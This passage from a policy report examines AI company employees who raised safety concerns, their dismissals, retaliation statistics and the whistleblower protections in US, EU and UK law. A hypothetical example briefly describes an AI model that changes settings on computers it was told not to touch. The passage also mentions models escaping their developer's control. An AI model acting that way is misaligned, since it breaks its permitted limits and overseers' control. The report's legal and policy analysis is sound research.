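| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Dec 2023 – Mar 2024 | Harmful images | Internal report, then officials and the board | Still employed in March 2024 | Its filters withstood his technique | Same job |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Apr 2024 | Weak security | Memo to directors | Dismissed | Leaking | Founded an investment fund |
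| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Apr 2024 | Recklessness about advanced AI | Refused exit terms; open letter | Resigned | None needed | AI Futures Project |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety's low priority | Internally, then on X | Resigned | Altman agreed there was more to do | Anthropic |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Jan 2026 | Adult mode | Internally | Dismissed | Sex discrimination, which she denies | Unknown |
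| Devin Kim, xAI | Sued June 2026 | Safety and bias of Grok | Internally, he says | Dismissed | Unknown | Heads an AI safety think tank |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Sept 2026 | Race to superintelligence | Posts on X | Resigned | It has strong safeguards | Unknown |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Sept 2026 | Human extinction | Posts on X | Kept their jobs | None needed | Same jobs |
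| Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, OpenAI | Oct 2026 | Unreadable reasoning; outside access | Internally and on X | Dismissed | Mishandled sensitive information | Unknown |
| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | Oct 2026 | Pace of AI development | July letter; posts on X | Dismissed | Mishandled sensitive information | Unknown |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | Oct 2026 | Trial-and-error culture | Essay | Resigned | It pauses when it needs to | Unknown |

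Alarming statements alone don't seem to explain who lost their jobs. Hubinger's estimate of the danger was about the same as Balesni's. Nolan points out that it is also close to the 10% that the typical machine learning researcher gave in a 2022 survey question about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's employer also agreed with much of what he said. Most of the people who were dismissed had done something besides state an opinion. Gebru had defied an instruction, Mitchell had copied files, Aschenbrenner had gone to the board, and Balesni and Korbak had worked closely with an outsider.

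Safety staff often have to share or copy internal information, because they can't get an independent opinion on a danger without telling someone about it, or prove that managers ignored a warning without keeping a copy. Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and the three researchers dismissed in October all lost their jobs over how they handled information. A company with strict confidentiality rules can usually find a breach by anyone who does this work energetically, whether or not it would have looked for one by a quieter employee.

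### How often whistleblowers suffer elsewhere

The best-known figure on retaliation comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases where the whistleblower was a named employee, that person was fired, left under duress, or had their duties significantly changed. Employees brought only about 17% of the frauds to light, and some stayed anonymous, so the 82% is based on fewer than 40 cases.

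Surveys usually find lower rates:

- The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from US federal employees, surveyed federal workers in 1992 and 2010. Each time, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats.
- In the Ethics Resource Center's 2013 survey of American workers, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. Its successor organisation put the figure at 79% in 2020. Employers can hardly have changed that much in seven years, so differences in the surveys and in what respondents counted as retaliation probably explain much of the rise.

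Dyck and colleagues found a high rate partly because they studied large scandals and people whose names had become public. Most reports in surveys involve lesser misconduct, such as padded expenses, and a supervisor who hears about that has less reason to force out a witness than an executive facing prison. Surveys of current staff also miss people who have already lost their jobs, which lowers the reported rate of retaliation, but respondents can count being shunned or given a bad assignment as retaliation, which raises it.

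In both the AI cases and the fraud cases, the people are named and the dispute is public. But most AI researchers warn about risks rather than crimes, so their managers have less reason to fear prosecution. The researchers also find work more easily than the fraud whistleblowers, many of whom had to change industry or move to another town. Mitchell was at Hugging Face by the end of the year. This advantage may apply mostly to well-known researchers, since a policy manager or junior tester who loses a job over a warning has less to offer a rival company.

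### What it takes to prove retaliation

An employee whose complaint is legally protected must still connect it to the dismissal, which requires showing that the people who made the decision knew about the complaint. Aschenbrenner could show this easily if OpenAI's formal warning was in writing. Showing it is harder when a personnel department investigates and a manager who has never heard of the complaint signs the dismissal, although a court may still find retaliation if someone with a grudge started the investigation.

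Timing can support an inference that a dismissal was retaliation. Google ended Gebru's employment one day after her email to colleagues, whereas Aschenbrenner kept his job for months after his memo. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that a gap of 20 months did not suggest a connection. It also held that an employer may proceed with a decision it was already considering when it learned of a complaint. Timing is weaker evidence at a company where safety staff object to something every week, because nearly any dismissal will closely follow an objection.

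Comparing the employee with colleagues who did the same thing is often more revealing. If half of Google's researchers submitted papers a day before the deadline and only Gebru had to withdraw hers, lateness can't have been the problem, though Dean also criticised the paper's content. The three OpenAI researchers could be compared with the others whom security staff questioned about the leak. If some of those others had also used Signal with outsiders but had kept quiet about safety, their treatment would show whether OpenAI applied its rule evenly. OpenAI hasn't said whom else it questioned or what it found.

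An employee can also try to show that the stated reason is false. It helps if the company's explanation has changed over time or relies on a rule the company had previously ignored. Korbak says he has nothing in writing, which leaves him little to disprove. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may have learned to say less after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, when telling him the exact reason made the company look worse. Employers also have honest reasons to say little, such as protecting a colleague who complained about discrimination. Even a false reason isn't always a cover for retaliation, because a manager might be hiding a personal dislike or an embarrassing budget cut.

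The hardest cases are those in which both sides are partly right. If a company dismisses a critic for sending a document outside, when it normally gives only a written warning for that, the critic has broken a rule and the company has also punished the criticism. Aschenbrenner says this happened to him.

Few employees won whistleblower cases in the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law passed after the Enron fraud. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly found that employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. Many lost because the law didn't cover them or they had missed a deadline, so the low win rates don't show that most complaints were unfounded.

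Kim's lawsuit may produce more evidence than the other disputes have. In a California state court, he claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He says that trying to put guardrails on Grok made him a target for the company's leaders, Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports. A plaintiff can demand internal messages and question managers under oath, so if the case doesn't settle, outsiders may see how xAI reached its decision. For now, these are his allegations. He now runs a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which gives him relevant expertise but also a professional interest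 in the allegations.

### What so few cases can establish

The dismissal rate depends almost entirely on whom one includes. Of the 11 people in the table who did not resign, eight (73%) were dismissed, if Gebru is counted. That looks close to the finding on corporate fraud. The July letter had 867 named signatories on its first day. If they are added to the table, and nearly all are assumed to have kept their jobs, the rate falls to about 1%. Neither number is a good estimate, because journalists seek out people who were dismissed, and signing the letter was hardly dissent.

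Some critics would lose their jobs even if no company ever retaliated. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 safety staff at frontier companies object strongly to something each year, and that companies dismiss 4% of staff annually for unrelated reasons. About eight critics a year would be dismissed by coincidence, and some would sincerely believe their objections were the reason. The three OpenAI dismissals also came out of one investigation, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

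The cases show that public criticism doesn't always end a career at a frontier company, and that experienced safety staff can lose their jobs without the public learning exactly why. That uncertainty alone can silence people. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has a personal stake in the matter, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing him, because his colleagues don't know what could get them dismissed.

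A count of all objections and what happened to the people who raised them would be far more useful than another famous case. The House Democrats sought part of that count by asking whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the employees were reportedly told the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. She doesn't name the two employees or say whether they still work there.

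## What the law and company policies protect

If OpenAI had dismissed the two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring, they might have had no legal claim. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether the law would have protected someone who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and told a government body. American whistleblower law is a collection of narrow statutes. Those for private companies mostly protect workers who report that their employer has broken the law. Hardly any law forbids a company to release a dangerous AI model, so an employee can be right about a danger and still have nothing illegal to report. A federal statute protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it covers only government employees.

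A hypothetical engineer in San Francisco trains AI models to work alone on long tasks. Her company's newest model sometimes changes settings on computers it was told not to touch. Hospitals are waiting to use it, and she believes its mistakes could kill about 20 patients in the first year, in separate accidents. Her manager has listened to her concerns and disagrees. The planned release follows the company's safety framework and, as far as she can tell, breaks no law. She wants to tell a government official without losing her job.

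### California

California's general whistleblower law wouldn't protect the engineer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law covers employees in every industry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has also protected some reports of dangers that break no law. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "covered employee" may report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines narrowly. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with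 a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

The engineer expects 20 deaths, which is too few to count. Even 200 expected deaths would count only if more than 50 people died or were seriously injured in a single incident. LawAI adds that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside this part of the definition, however large the attack.

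She might not be a covered employee either. The term means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", and LawAI thinks courts could read it in very different ways. It might include everyone in information security, because theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can be such an incident, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. An engineer whose job is to make models more capable, as Coxon's was, could fall outside both groups. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

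Now suppose she tests models for hacking ability and believes this one could shut down a power grid without human direction and kill hundreds of people. According to the text on FindLaw, she could tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Reporters and outside evaluators aren't on the list, so the section wouldn't protect conversations with METR or Redwood like the ones Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI dismissed them for.

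Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the employee who made a report and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. This could matter a great deal at OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group has no formal step for taking a disagreement to the board. However, the law doesn't prohibit a company from identifying who sent an anonymous report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but if the company identifies and punishes her, she can claim protection only if she had "reasonable cause" for her belief.

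If she sued, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. That rule would help employees most in disputes like Aschenbrenner's, where the company can point to a real breach of its rules. A judge could also temporarily block the retaliation while the case continued, and would consider whether the retaliation might frighten her colleagues into silence.

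The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a frontier company. Damages and legal fees are a more serious threat.

### When a company's own promises become law

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, both of which were previously voluntary. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk as well. Any employee, covered or not, may report a suspected breach of these duties to the government under the general whistleblower law.

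This gives employees a reason to care about a framework's exact wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The vaguer a framework is, the harder it is for an employee to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke it. Anthropic replaced its 2023 pledge to pause with a weaker one. If it had kept the original pledge, its employees might now have been able to report a breach of it.

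### New York and Illinois

The engineer would be much better protected if she moved to her company's New York office. New York's general law, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects workers who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and would also protect her if she refused to work on the release.

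She would normally have to tell a supervisor first, which she has done, and allow a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. She could skip this step if the danger were imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that the supervisor already knew about it and wouldn't act. She could then go to a regulator, the police or a member of Congress, but the statute doesn't protect a disclosure to a newspaper.

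If a company retaliated against an employee, she would have two years to sue and the right to a jury trial. The court could order her reinstatement, lost pay and, if the company had acted maliciously, punitive damages. But the company could defend itself by showing that it dismissed her for another reason, and a judge could make her pay its legal costs if her case had no basis.

New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, adds nothing to this. An early version protected whistleblowers, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the final version has no such provisions. An ordinary employment statute therefore protects her better than California's specialised one.

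Illinois has both kinds of law. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has covered employees who believe in good faith that a practice poses a substantial and specific danger, including when they report it internally, according to Vedder Price's *Expanded Employee Whistleblower Protections Are in Effect in Illinois*. Illinois is therefore an exception among the states too, though Sayidali and colleagues name only New York.

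The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely copies the whistleblower section of California's SB 53, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Illinois section takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law is weaker in some respects. It leaves out California's rules on legal fees, burden of proof and court orders, doesn't let individuals sue over violations, and doesn't include retaliation in its list of fines. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* reports that the new law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which may give a dismissed employee a remedy.

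In any of these states, the engineer would have to be careful with documents. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

### Europe

The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in their place. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may go straight to the authorities, and may go public if the authorities don't act in time or they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. If the employer then treats them badly, it has to prove that it had a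 justified reason.

The directive protects reports of breaches, but it may leave a smaller gap than California's general law because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including large-scale dangers to public health and safety. A reckless release may therefore be illegal in Europe but lawful in most of the United States. An engineer in Paris could argue that her company hadn't done enough about the hospital errors. The company would reply that it had assessed them, and that 20 deaths in separate accidents aren't a systemic risk.

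In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions. An employee of an American company in San Francisco could use it, but European law probably couldn't stop the company from firing her, so she would have to rely on staying anonymous.

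British law is simpler on this point. It protects a worker who reports a danger to someone's health or safety if she reasonably believes that the danger is likely and that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger needn't be illegal or threaten more than one person. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London would be legally protected if she told her employer about the hospital errors. Reporting outside the company is harder because no AI regulator is clearly responsible for receiving such reports.

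### Securities law

American securities law protects investors, but employees of AI companies have tried to use it because it covers almost every company that sells shares. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone from hindering a person from reporting a possible securities violation to SEC staff, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies, such as the energy company Monolith Resources, which paid $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements had required employees to give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

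In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had made a similar complaint about OpenAI, alleging that its agreements required staff to give up such rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and pointed to changes it had made to its exit documents.

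No penalty has become public. The complaint's clearest effect may have been political. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, took up the matter with OpenAI and introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers the following year. He cited the industry's restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements when he introduced it, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

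The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules to a superior, a federal agency or Congress. A dismissed employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can win reinstatement and back pay. The company can't force the case into private arbitration. Anthropic's employees gained these protections through its share offering in November. OpenAI is still private, but a separate federal law protects its staff from retaliation for reporting securities violations, though only if they go to the SEC before the company retaliates.

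Neither law would protect the engineer for reporting a danger to patients, however serious, if her company has been honest with investors. But if its prospectus says the model "could" make dangerous errors, and she knows it already made several in a hospital trial, she might have a securities violation to report. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue Alphabet for describing a risk as hypothetical after it had materialised. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

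### The federal bill

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would close most of the gap. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far. It covers violations of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. The engineer could report the hospital errors without naming a law or expecting more than 50 casualties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill covers security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo.

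The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a superior, and someone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Companies couldn't require employees to agree in advance to arbitration instead of suing. Arbitration is private, so an employer can lose a case without its other employees or the public learning what happened.

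Sayidali and colleagues say the bill doesn't yet address everything that discourages insiders from speaking out. Legal 500 points out that it offers no reward. Double back pay might not cover forfeited equity, depending on what a court counted as pay. Reinstatement after a long lawsuit would come too late for a foreign researcher who had 60 days to find another sponsor. The bill also wouldn't protect someone who went to a newspaper after officials had ignored her.

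Congress has had several chances to pass the bill. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 organisations urged the Senate committee handling it to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The original bill was still pending on 5 November.

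According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December. If the protections don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, a member will have to reintroduce them. Senators from both parties support the bill, so it could still pass after the change of control.

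Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken employees' existing protections. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If it displaced SB 53's whistleblower section without an equally strong substitute, Californians would lose protection. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, is rewriting it to override only less stringent state laws.

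The engineer's position, assuming that she works where each law applies, is roughly this:

| Law | Does it cover her? | Does it cover the hospital danger? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Yes | No, because nothing is illegal | Damages |
| California's SB 53 | Doubtful | No, because it is too small | Damages, legal fees, court orders |
| New York's general law | Yes | Probably | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages |
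| Illinois' general law | Yes | Probably | Reinstatement, back pay |
| Illinois' AI law, from 2027 | Doubtful | No, because it is too small | Unclear |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | Only if the release breaches the Act | Varies by country |
| British law | Yes | Probably | Compensation with no upper limit |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, at a listed company | Only if the company misled investors | Reinstatement, back pay |
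| Federal AI bill, if enacted | Yes | Probably | Reinstatement, double back pay |

### What the companies promise

A company can protect more than the law requires. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in late 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy bans retaliation against people who report in good faith, provides an anonymous hotline, and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. It covers breaches of the law and company policy, including the Preparedness Framework.

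Anthropic's policy is more closely tied to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, the company promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the executive responsible for the framework, and a route to the board if the report was about that executive. Staff can also ask informally about a possible breach, which is useful to someone who isn't ready to accuse anybody. The framework also made McCandlish's promise about non-disparagement clauses official policy, so those clauses can't stop people from raising safety concerns in public. That goes further than the state laws, which don't protect public statements.

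Neither policy helps the engineer much. The formal channels are mainly for reporting violations of the framework, but she thinks the framework itself is too weak. She can still tell her managers, but they have already decided. She would also find it hard to enforce a promise of no retaliation, because a company can rewrite its internal policies and may argue that they aren't contracts.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had not, though Anthropic's policy became public later. Researchers choosing between job offers can't compare unpublished policies, even if those policies are good.

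The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, launched a campaign that same month for companies to publish these policies, along with figures on how many reports they receive and what happens afterwards. Those figures would be more informative than the policies, because a company can easily copy good wording from a competitor.

### Outside help and known results

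An employee who doubts her own judgement can get advice before reporting anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service called Third Opinion, which passes anonymous questions to independent experts and asks people not to include confidential information. The engineer could ask whether errors like those she has seen usually disappear with more training. Another non-profit, Psst, runs an encrypted online "safe" where workers can leave information, and its lawyers look for others who have reported the same problem. A concern is harder to ignore when several workers report it, and those workers are harder to fire.

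There is little public evidence of what happens to people who use the official channels. After Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, Microsoft blocked some prompts, but Aschenbrenner says he received a formal warning for his memo to OpenAI's directors. No court is known to have ruled on SB 53's whistleblower section, which is less than a year old. The anonymous channels may be working well without outsiders knowing, since people have no reason to tell a journalist about a problem that was quietly fixed.

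### Leaks, security and weak claims

Companies fear that stronger protection will encourage leaks, and Achiam's worry that colleagues would stop trusting safety staff applies here too. But these laws mostly protect reports to officials and managers, who can keep them confidential, so they don't give employees a general right to publish. A safe way to reach a regulator may prevent some leaks by giving frustrated employees an alternative to the press.

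Government offices can also leak or be broken into, and a report might describe how to defeat a model's safeguards. Illinois lawmakers tried to reduce this risk by exempting whistleblower reports from public records requests, but they seem to have cited the wrong section of the act. The exemption refers to reports made under Section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Regulators also need secure systems and staff with enough technical knowledge to judge which details they need.

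Employers also worry about weak claims, including complaints by people who expect to lose their jobs anyway. A past case under the federal standard of "substantial and specific danger" helps address this worry. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads around the capital less safe, and the government later dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court held that judges should consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Chambers, who had described a specific, existing danger without predicting a catastrophe, won her job back the following year.

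If courts applied the same test to AI, the engineer would have a fairly strong case, because she has seen the errors and knows which customers are waiting. Hubinger's warning about human extinction would have more difficulty meeting the test. The harm would be extremely serious, but it is further away and experts disagree about how likely it is. An employee with that fear would do better to report something concrete, such as a monitor that doesn't work or a test that the company skipped. The legal test would therefore exclude many vague complaints and some of the warnings that matter most if the pessimists are right.

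Protection from dismissal also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a report. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. In New York, the engineer could report the hospital errors and keep her job, but the official who believed her might still have no power to delay the release.
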